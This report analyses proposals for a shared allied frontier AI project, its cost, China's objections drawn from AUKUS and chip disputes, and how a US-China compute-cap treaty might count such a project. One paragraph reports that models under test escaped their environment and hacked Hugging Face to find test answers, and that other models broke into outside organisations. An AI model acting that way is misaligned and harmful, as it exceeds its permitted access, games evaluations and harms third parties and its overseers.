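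| Votes | US leadership, perhaps with tiers by contribution | Full votes for core members only; no formula | Oversight by members, free hand for managers; no formula | Shared key decisions; no formula |
| National projects | Folded in at a late stage | Bought out or absorbed | Companies build on the shared model | No rule |

### A partnership led by Washington

Belfield's scheme has four parts, linked by control of advanced chips. Governments would regulate the training of frontier models at home, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that they did so properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield calls a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, states that failed the check could not import the best chips. Members would also promise not to use their own chips for excessively risky training. The allied partnership would carry out the frontier training.

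The chips agreement would need only a few active members, because the key chip companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All five would also be in the partnership, the Netherlands through the EU. The states that decided who could import chips would therefore be building the most powerful models together. The actual Non-Proliferation Treaty is different, because Article I bars the United States from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, including its allies. Belfield's version is closer to the American draft of 1965, which would have restricted outsiders without ruling out the Multilateral Force.

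Belfield rejects a joint project with China as "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of theft is high. He accepts that Beijing might see the chips agreement as hostile, but argues that existing export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access if inspectors could verify its compliance. In the plan for the partnership, agreements with adversaries come in the last of five phases, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining projects.

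The closest precedent, in Belfield's view, is the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from allied countries. The partners belong to three tiers, which reflect their financial contributions and affect how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get aircraft. Belfield also mentions Britain's Polaris and Trident missiles. In both cases the ally got something valuable, but the United States stayed in charge of the design.

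The Secure Chips Agreement could also include a technical veto, using chips that would not begin a large training run until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Belfield suggests this mainly to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, but partners could also use it on each other, as with two-key missiles, which neither government could fire alone. However, the signatures would control only the start of a run. Once training was over, a member with a copy of the weights could run the model on other chips without anyone's approval.

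### A project without Washington

Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the June order. He normally argues that allies should bargain for access to American models, and still calls that the best available course. But he thinks that if frontier AI determines which states are powerful, and Washington cannot be relied on to share it, the only real remedy is for allies to own a frontier model.

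He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they depend too heavily on American protection. He also expects Washington to draw members away one at a time by offering data centres and exemptions from export controls. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money, staff and sites irrevocably, and a government that left early would lose its stake. States outside the core could buy guaranteed access on slightly worse terms, without full voting rights.

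A small group of founders would run the project like a private AI company. Each government would appoint a senior official, a "czar", to deal with the project, but these officials would stay out of technical work. Companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would supply staff and expertise and would not survive in their present form. Leicht argues that these companies have failed to reach the frontier and that the best researchers would not join a project that simply continued them. The Oxford memo proposes a smaller change for national companies, which would stop duplicating the basic model and specialise in products built on it.

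Neither plan gives enough detail about who would hold the weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to choose between licensing the models, running them from a central body that gives members access, and releasing them openly. A central body could withdraw members' access, although members would have a say in running it. Licences that came with a copy of the weights would let each government use the model as it liked. An open release would also give the weights to China, Russia and anyone else who wanted them.

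Where the project trains its models affects custody too. A single European site cannot supply enough power for a frontier training run, so Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope to use distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. In the methods best suited to long distances, each site usually trains its own full copy and the sites periodically combine their results. Pooling compute in this way would tend to put a copy of the weights in every host country. The designers of the MLF relied on mixed crews and a launch rule requiring unanimous consent, but a government that already has the weights on its own territory is harder to stop from using them on its own.

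Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that countries have reason to own a model both because they could lose access to other models and because buyers have no say in how companies train and test them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. A partnership of democracies could reward honesty in its models and avoid the commercial race, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that this would not make it careful "by default". A new laboratory trying to catch up within two years would also be under heavy pressure to cut corners.

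### The cost

Leicht presents his figure as an informed guess, good to the right order of magnitude. His separate estimates come close to the total he gives:

| Item | Billions of dollars over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for lost shares in American companies | 65 |
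| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented compute and state supercomputers, until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Sum | 486–511 |

The sum is far above what the Oxford memo suggests. The memo projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, and that infrastructure will require tens of billions in all. Part of the gap exists because the Oxford figures are for one run and one cluster, whereas Leicht's sum also covers four years of experiments, staff and politics. But the Oxford projections also look low. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what the memo expected the hardware of the world's leading cluster to cost in 2026. Belfield, writing two years earlier,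 expected a frontier programme to need hundreds of billions by 2030.

Supporters reply that this is why countries should share the cost. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten governments can divide a bill that none of them could pay alone. Leicht compares the total to special debt packages Germany has taken on, and notes that the governments would own a valuable company if the project worked. This is a fair defence of the price, but it doesn't justify the risk. Leicht admits that he is asking some of the world's most cautious governments to stake their credit on one speculative project.

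Leicht and the Oxford group disagree about what a failed attempt would be worth. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment "is not all-or-nothing", since it would still leave members with data centres, trained people and better data. Leicht thinks a project that stays months behind the frontier is not worth having for this purpose, because if Washington shares its best models, allies can buy them more cheaply, and if Washington withholds them, a second-rate model will not protect allies. The June order does not fully support this view. A model some months old could cover most ordinary uses during a short cut-off. Anthropic's older models did so in June, but a future order might include them. Leicht has the better argument on cyber-defence, because defenders need to find flaws before an attacker with the best model does.

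### Speed and dependence

Leicht thinks a project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, if things go well. The frontier would move in the meantime, and AI agents already do much of the work at the leading companies. A newcomer would have to begin with agents bought from its competitors, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones. International projects also tend to be slow. Belfield concedes that the F-35 program, on which he models his proposal, is notorious for delays and overspending.

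The replies to these objections rely mainly on recruiting researchers. Leicht would hire them from the American companies, so that they bring the latest methods with them, but he warns that this may stop working as those companies compartmentalize their secrets. According to the Oxford memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weak evidence of how many would move, since it includes people who left for America long ago and are well paid there. Speed is probably the hardest objection to answer, because more money cannot fully make up for a late start if the leaders' models are helping them pull ahead.

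A project without the United States would also need American chips, as the Oxford memo acknowledges in its notes. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe has about a tenth of the working AI compute of the United States, and that a large gap will probably last until at least 2030. The US government could block the sale of chips as easily as it blocked access to Fable.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the members would stop supplying things that American companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. He hopes that Nvidia, the main American chip designer, would then lobby the White House on the project's behalf. He calls this a highly risky bet. The plan would use the allies' control of the supply chain against Washington, while Belfield wants them to exercise that control alongside it. Australia,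 one of Leicht's core members, has joined Pax Silica to cooperate with the United States on the same supply chain.

Still, depending on imported chips is less dangerous than depending on remote access. A company can switch off a remote service in an evening, as Anthropic did, while a chip embargo leaves the buyer with the chips already delivered. This advantage would disappear if exporters adopted another of Belfield's safeguards, under which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed approval from abroad. Allies planning their own project would have good reason to refuse such chips.

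### What governments had committed to

By the summer of 2026, governments had committed to far less than any of these plans proposed. At Evian, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to The Next Web, the lunch with the AI companies produced no binding commitments, and Carney reportedly supported American leadership on rules and standards, not a shared model. The trusted partners scheme was still under discussion when Washington lifted the restrictions that had prompted it.

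The EU had committed the most money. Abecassis and colleagues value its commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, including five "gigafactories" planned for 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Together the gigafactories would hold about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's estimate. They could become the base of a joint project, but the EU had promised only computing capacity, not a frontier laboratory. Leicht complains that the Commission has repeatedly reduced such plans to a fraction of their original ambition.

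The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded to the June order by seeking to regain access for Europe. She asked for cooperation on frontier AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). In August, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey were still describing how a partnership "could begin", and they named no government that had agreed to join one.

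## China's objections to allied technology sharing and the 2026 talks with Washington

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they did not limit what either country may build. Neither government has published anything suggesting that they discussed what America's allies might receive. The evidence on how China regards technology sharing among those allies comes from other disputes, mainly over submarines and computer chips.

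### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine of "strategic stability" between the two powers.

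AI evidently came up anyway. Ten days later, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving the subject into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reported that Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in July that China was willing to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI. The content of that consensus is unclear.

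By then the two governments were preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the AI race. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

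Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi said the two countries should each develop their own strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He wanted them to prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control. Trump agreed that they should keep talking. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

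Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American version calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese promised it "in November". Since both called it the *next* exchange, they were probably counting the New York talks as the first.

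Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum, separate from the AI channel, on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

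### Shenzhen

Before the third meeting, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

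Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he would not allow strong regulations to control AI.

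Bessent was more specific on his return, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked this among the trip's main achievements.

The Chinese account contains neither of these agreements. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control at all times, and that Trump proposed cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's English-language *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports this decision.

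In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The commitment Bessent described is far broader, covering every military decision, but so far only the American side has described it. If China accepted it, it was the largest commitment of the year. The word "involved" is also imprecise. It could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer switches the system on and leaves it running.

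### Nothing binding

None of this is a treaty, and neither country is legally bound by it. The dialogue had barely started. On 17 November the promised session had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had happened. The presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that did not replace a meeting of officials with an agenda. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

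The published agenda also contains no limit on how capable a model may be, how much compute a country may use, or what it may give to other countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes exchanges on testing and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development". The topic closest to technology transfer was intellectual property, which Asia Times mentioned in July. On that topic, Washington complains that Chinese companies copy American models, which is unrelated to what the United States might share with Britain or Japan.

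On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further unilateral limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies, according to BigGo Finance. Xi still met Trump and endorsed cooperation on AI safety. One meeting is weak evidence, but it suggests that Beijing can separate its dispute over chips from talks on AI risk when it wants to.

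### The submarines for Australia

AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is the best guide to how China responds when Washington gives an ally sensitive technology. Its main project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Under the March 2023 plan, the United States would sell Australia three boats from the early 2030s, with an option on two more, and Britain and Australia would then build a new class together. Australia would be the first member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to operate a nuclear-powered submarine. India leased one from the Soviet Union in 1988, but it has never joined the treaty.

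China's case starts from the fact that American and British naval reactors run on uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent, which is also suitable for bombs. In July 2022 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, whose later report attacked NATO's nuclear sharing, and a Chinese nuclear industry institute estimated that the fuel for eight submarines would be enough for 64 to 80 weapons. This works out at 200 to 250 kilograms per submarine and 25 kilograms per weapon, the quantity that the IAEA uses as its yardstick. In a working paper for the treaty's review conference that summer, and in many statements since, China has argued that two nuclear states cannot deliver tonnes of such material to a non-nuclear one without violating the treaty's object and purpose.

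The wording of Articles I and II offers little support for this argument. A submarine reactor is neither a weapon nor an explosive device, and the articles would forbid supplying its fuel only if Australia were trying to make a bomb. China therefore relies mostly on the treaty's purpose, as the Soviet Union did when it complained that nuclear sharing violated the spirit of the treaty.

China has a better argument about inspection. The treaty requires inspection only of nuclear material in peaceful activities, which do not include powering a warship. The negotiators left this gap knowingly, partly because Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons lets a state take material out of normal inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, after making an arrangement with the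 agency. The state must declare how much material is involved and promise not to use it for weapons, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets.

No state has used paragraph 14. China says that the IAEA's members have never agreed on what the paragraph covers, and that its drafters did not have in mind a nuclear state delivering weapons-grade uranium. It wants all the members to negotiate the rules in a special committee, and the three AUKUS governments to stop until those negotiations are finished. The three governments reply that Australia and the agency's staff should work out the arrangement, which then goes to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency.

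They also argue that Australia would struggle to turn the fuel into a bomb. Australia will receive the fuel inside welded reactor units that never need refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To make a weapon, it would have to cut open a reactor and treat the fuel in a chemical plant it does not have, and its allies would notice that a submarine was missing.

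This argument is convincing for Australia but less so for countries that might follow its example. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned within days of the announcement that another government could cite the precedent, remove uranium from inspection for a submarine and use it for a bomb. Iran had told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors. At the 2022 review conference, Indonesia, which has no dispute with Australia as serious as China's, also asked for stricter oversight of naval fuel.

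China has had little effect on the AUKUS submarine project itself. It got the IAEA's board to take up AUKUS as a separate item in November 2021 and has kept it on the agenda. At the agency's General Conference in September 2022, it circulated a draft resolution against the plan, then withdrew it when it could not find enough votes. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, reported that month that he was satisfied with how the three governments were cooperating, and China complained that he had taken their side. The serious threats to the timetable have come from American and British shipyards, which are struggling to build enough submarines for their own navies. China's campaign has at least made it harder for the three governments to settle the inspection rules quietly. But they did not need China to sign anything, so Beijing had much less to bargain with than Moscow had in the 1960s.

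It is unclear how much China fears an Australian bomb. Its foreign ministry said on the day AUKUS was announced that the pact damaged regional peace and fuelled an arms race, and long-range submarines near its coast are reason enough for China to object. Once delivered, the submarines would be under Australian command, and the United States would have no veto over their use. Australia would have more control over them than West Germany would have had over missiles in the Multilateral Force, though the submarines would be conventionally armed.

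China's response to South Korea also suggests that the principle only partly explains its objections. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. China asked both countries to meet their non-proliferation obligations and urged Seoul to be prudent, but it did not campaign against the plan as it had against AUKUS. South Korean officials have spoken of using uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which would explain some of China's restraint. Beijing was also trying to improve relations with Seoul at the time.

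### Exclusive groups and chips

China has mostly complained that others are shutting it out of AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies, and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi's remark in September 2026 about not guarding against each other is part of the same argument.

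China says much the same about Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Its foreign ministry has answered questions about the group by asking all parties to respect market principles and keep supply chains stable. This is the ministry's standard language on semiconductors, and it is much milder than its statements on AUKUS.

China objects to being left out of allied technology sharing, but it also forms groups of its own. According to Asia Times, China concluded AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing would answer that its partnerships do not deny anything to anyone else. This does distinguish them from the American chip controls, though China has restricted exports too.

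China's complaint has the most substance when it concerns those controls. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Three months later Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines that China cannot replace, agreed to impose restrictions as well. China called the American measures an abuse of export controls and challenged them at the World Trade Organization. From August 2023 China required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which the world's manufacturers buy largely from China.

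Washington has not been consistent since. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue, but in November 2026 Washington tightened its controls. Beijing has been ambivalent as well. In 2025 its officials cited security risks to discourage Chinese companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had just approved for sale. They wanted the controls lifted but did not want to rely on a supplier that could cut them off again. European governments drew a similar lesson from the American cut-off of June 2026. Asia Times found that Chinese commentators broadly agreed that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

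Moscow objected to what West Germany would get from the Multilateral Force, so permission to form a matching force in the Warsaw Pact did not resolve its complaint. Access to the technology or membership in the force would not have resolved it either. By contrast, China's grievance over chips would largely disappear if Washington sold it the chips, and its grievance over Pax Silica might shrink if it could join.

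### Japan and Taiwan

No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on a frontier AI project shared among American allies, or on Japanese or Taiwanese access to frontier AI. No leading Chinese scholar or commentator appears to have discussed what a particular ally would gain from such a project. In the Chinese accounts of the September and November summits, Xi raised Taiwan and AI but did not connect them.

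The silence proves little, because no government had agreed to join such a project. Moscow did not send its formal protest against the Multilateral Force until more than two years after Washington first offered the force to its allies.

China again came closest to a relevant statement when discussing AUKUS. Under the second part of that partnership, the three countries share other military technology, including AI. During a trial in Britain in April 2023, they exchanged AI models and retrained them while drones were in flight. These were small systems for recognising military targets, not frontier AI, but the allies were still giving each other working models. China had protested specifically about the submarines but did not do so about this exchange.

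China reacted more sharply a year later, when the three governments said they were considering working with Japan. Its foreign ministry expressed grave concern, repeated its opposition to exclusive groups, and said that Japan in particular should learn from history and be prudent in military matters. The objection to exclusive groups would apply to any new member, but the warning was specific to Japan. That warning is the closest Beijing has come to saying about an ally and shared AI what Andrei Gromyko said about West Germany and nuclear weapons.

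China has since acted on that concern in other fields. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's armed forces, and to any buyer who would use them to strengthen Japan militarily. That same month, Chinese arms control specialists published a report accusing the Japanese right of wanting nuclear weapons. Japan invaded China in the 1930s, and today it has advanced industry, tonnes of separated plutonium and an American security guarantee. Soviet leaders described West Germany in similar terms. If China came to regard frontier AI as a weapon, it could make the same argument against Japan's access to it.

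Taiwan raises a different problem, because Beijing regards the island as part of China and objects to arming it with any weapon. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American sales of conventional weapons to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November.

Beijing also resists Taiwan's membership of international bodies unrelated to defence. It would probably oppose a Taiwanese seat in a joint AI project even if the project trained only medical models. Belfield's plan, which counts Taiwan as a member, would face this objection.

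## Would an allied AI project obstruct a US–China agreement?

No allied frontier AI project exists yet, and Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate limits on AI, so any answer must rest partly on the nuclear cases. Four things mattered in those cases: whether the rival feared a particular partner, whether the project gave partners control or only a voice, how much the sponsor valued the project compared with an agreement, and whether negotiators could find wording that banned what the rival opposed but allowed what the sponsor needed.

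### Partners, control, value and wording

The Soviet Union opposed allied nuclear sharing mainly because it feared West Germany. In 1963 Khrushchev offered to tolerate a multilateral force as long as West Germany could not take control of the weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti writes in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that for the Soviets "the main concern was Germany all along". For China, the closest equivalents to West Germany are Japan and Taiwan, so an AI project run by Canada, France and the Netherlands would not raise the same fear.

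But leaving out Japan and Taiwan would probably not satisfy China. The Soviet Union already faced American missile submarines, and it objected to the MLF because of what it would give West Germany. China, by contrast, is behind the United States in AI, and an allied project under American leadership would help to keep it behind whoever the partners were. Taiwan would be hard to leave out because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could accept the agreement's limits without being a party to it. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

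The MLF would have given its members part-ownership and a veto, but no power to fire its weapons. Belfield expects allies to have less control over a US-led AI project. He considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted according to funding, and thinks the US would reject all three because it could be blocked or outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions, with allies free to raise concerns or leave. Their role would be similar to West Germany's in the Nuclear Planning Group.

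Belfield suggests that allies might use the finished model remotely, or that the project might send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the weights can be used as they are.

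Whether a Soviet demand succeeded depended on American priorities. Johnson had stopped pressing for the MLF well before the treaty talks became serious, and Moscow got its ban. Washington would not give up two-key weapons or consultation, and Moscow stopped asking for a treaty that banned them. No American government has adopted a joint AI project, and in June 2026 Washington cut its allies off from two models that they were only renting. For now, the United States would give up very little by promising not to give allies the weights of frontier models. This could change if frontier training became so expensive that the United States needed allied money, electricity and chip factories, as Belfield expects.

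An allied project without the United States is harder for Washington to bargain away in talks with Beijing. Its members would have funded it because they did not trust Washington to keep supplying them, so they would be very unlikely to let Washington give it up on their behalf. It would resemble the British and French submarines in the SALT talks, which the United States did not own and could not offer to limit.

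Negotiators could solve the nuclear problem through wording because warheads are distinct objects. The treaty could ban their transfer without mentioning aircraft, bases or committees. For AI, the obvious line is between sharing a model's weights and allowing remote use of the model.

### Article I rewritten for AI

An AI version of Article I might read as follows:

> Each party undertakes not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, or control over such weights, directly or indirectly.

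Operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Control can mean the power to run the model without the supplier's agreement at the time of use, which adapts Johnson's 1966 definition to software.

This clause permits remote access because the weights stay with the American company, which can end the service at any time. China could still object that allies might train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The word "indirectly" might cover this, but a separate rule on distillation would be safer because the two governments could disagree about what the word covers.

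An encrypted copy of the weights could instead be stored in a German data centre and run only with a key that the American supplier keeps renewing. This is the closest AI equivalent of a two-key weapon, and the clause seems to allow it for the same reason that Article I allows American bombs in Germany. The comparison is imperfect because an allied crew would receive a live warhead only in war, while a hosted model would run every day on machines that German engineers can access.

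The allies would also want to be sure that the key kept working. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. The United States can break a contractual guarantee, so a contract does not give the ally control. Allies that remember June 2026 will want a technical guarantee, under which nobody in America can withdraw the key. But the ally could then run the model without American agreement, which the clause forbids.

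The clause would not stop allies from training a new model together from scratch. A model that ten governments train together belongs to all ten from the start, so nobody transfers it, whereas the warheads for the MLF would have been transferred from the American stockpile. The clause would stop an American company from contributing an existing model above the threshold, because a joint project is a "recipient".

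Closing that gap requires an equivalent of Article II, in which the other states promise not to make or acquire such models, and a ban on helping them do so. It also requires a rule for deciding which states these are. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a device before 1967. The threshold in the clause comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That paper counts between 50 and 100 models already above the threshold by mid-2025. Negotiators would need a much higher threshold to separate the two groups of states as clearly as the 1968 treaty did.

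The clause does not cover a project without the United States unless the project's members sign the agreement. The United States could promise not to assist such a project, but that would mean refusing chips to Canada and Germany to satisfy China. Leicht designed his "coercion shield" to resist that kind of embargo.

The clause would also restrict China. A company that publishes a model's weights transfers them to every recipient at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the threshold. If China used this wording to keep American weights out of Japan, it would also have to stop its own companies from publishing the weights of their best models.

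### Counting an allied project under a cap

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. It would halt progress towards such a system, perhaps for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The main limits are these:

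| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| New training run | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ |
| Smaller runs | Need approval above 10²² |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |

These limits are far below what an allied frontier project would use. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, 200,000 times the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s, the minimum planned for one of the EU's gigafactories, would need less than three hours. Under this treaty nobody would spend $500 billion on a joint project to reach the frontier, because America and China would also be barred from training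 frontier models.

The draft also avoids having to decide which country's total an allied project counts toward, because its cap applies to each run. Each member must enforce the cap on "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a run in Germany above 10²⁴ is illegal whether the owner is American, German or a consortium. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on the spot. China would therefore have a veto over an allied project's medium-sized training runs, a power unlike anything Moscow asked for in the dispute over the MLF.

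A per-run cap does not limit how many runs a country may carry out, however, and negotiators might want to limit totals as well, as they did for missiles. Imagine that they keep the ban at 10²⁴ operations and also allow the United States and China 20 full-sized runs a year each. An allied project has enough computing power for five. The numbers are invented, but they show why the counting rule matters:

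| How the agreement treats the allied project | US runs | Allied runs | Chinese runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it separately | 20 | 5 | 20 | The United States and its allies have 25 runs against China's 20 |
| Counts it with the United States | 15 | 5 | 20 | Totals are equal, but Washington gives up a quarter of its allowance |
| Leaves it out | 20 | No limit | 20 | The allies can put all their computing power into one run of 5 × 10²⁴ |

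If the agreement counts the project separately, China will probably ask for five more runs. Semenov made a similar demand in 1972, when he claimed the right to match any new British or French submarine. Counting the project with the United States is fair if Washington leads it and can decide when it trains. This would hardly work for a project that does not include the United States, because Washington would lose some of its own runs to a programme it could not stop.

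SALT left the allies out, which was tolerable because British and French missiles added little to arsenals of thousands. Leaving allies out of an AI agreement would be much worse. More computing power in a single run generally produces a more capable model, so the allies could put the equivalent of a quarter of one superpower's allowance into one run and train a stronger model than either superpower was allowed to have. China would also suspect American companies of moving their staff and ideas to the exempt project.

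MIRI's draft deals with that suspicion more thoroughly than the non-circumvention clause in SALT II did. It bars members from assisting banned research anywhere, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Allied governments would thus have a strong reason to join the agreement, but its governing council would initially consist of only the United States and China.

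Shared weights could still weaken the cap. One partner could train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, and five others could then each add 9 × 10²² in turn. The total would be 1.35 × 10²⁴, although no single run would have passed the limit for its type. Inspectors could prevent this because each run needs their approval, but they would have to track the model from country to country and add up the operations used in all its training.

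### Copies, skills and companies

The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether sharing can be reversed. Outsiders could check whether the 72 missiles Kohl offered to scrap were gone, but a government that promised to delete a model's weights could not prove that it had kept no copy. China would therefore have more reason than Moscow had to object before the first delivery, and Washington could not share a model now and expect to offer its deletion as a concession later.

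Old models lose their advantage as AI progress continues, which makes the problem less serious. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about a ninth as many. But if an agreement stopped progress, the copies that allies had already received would stay near the frontier for as long as it lasted. The more effective China expected the agreement to be, the more those earlier transfers would matter.

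Skills are even harder to take back than weights. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research to the American wartime bomb project, and the United States shut both countries out after the war. Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952, using much of what its scientists had learned. Rusk could promise Gromyko that sailors on the MLF ships would not learn how to make a warhead. The organisers of a joint AI project could not offer a similar assurance, because members would join partly to train their own engineers.

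Distributed training would cause particular trouble. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research on distributed training methods that could let someone build dangerous AI outside monitored sites. The project that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose would depend on distributed training, so its engineering research might break such an agreement even if it never trained a model above the cap.

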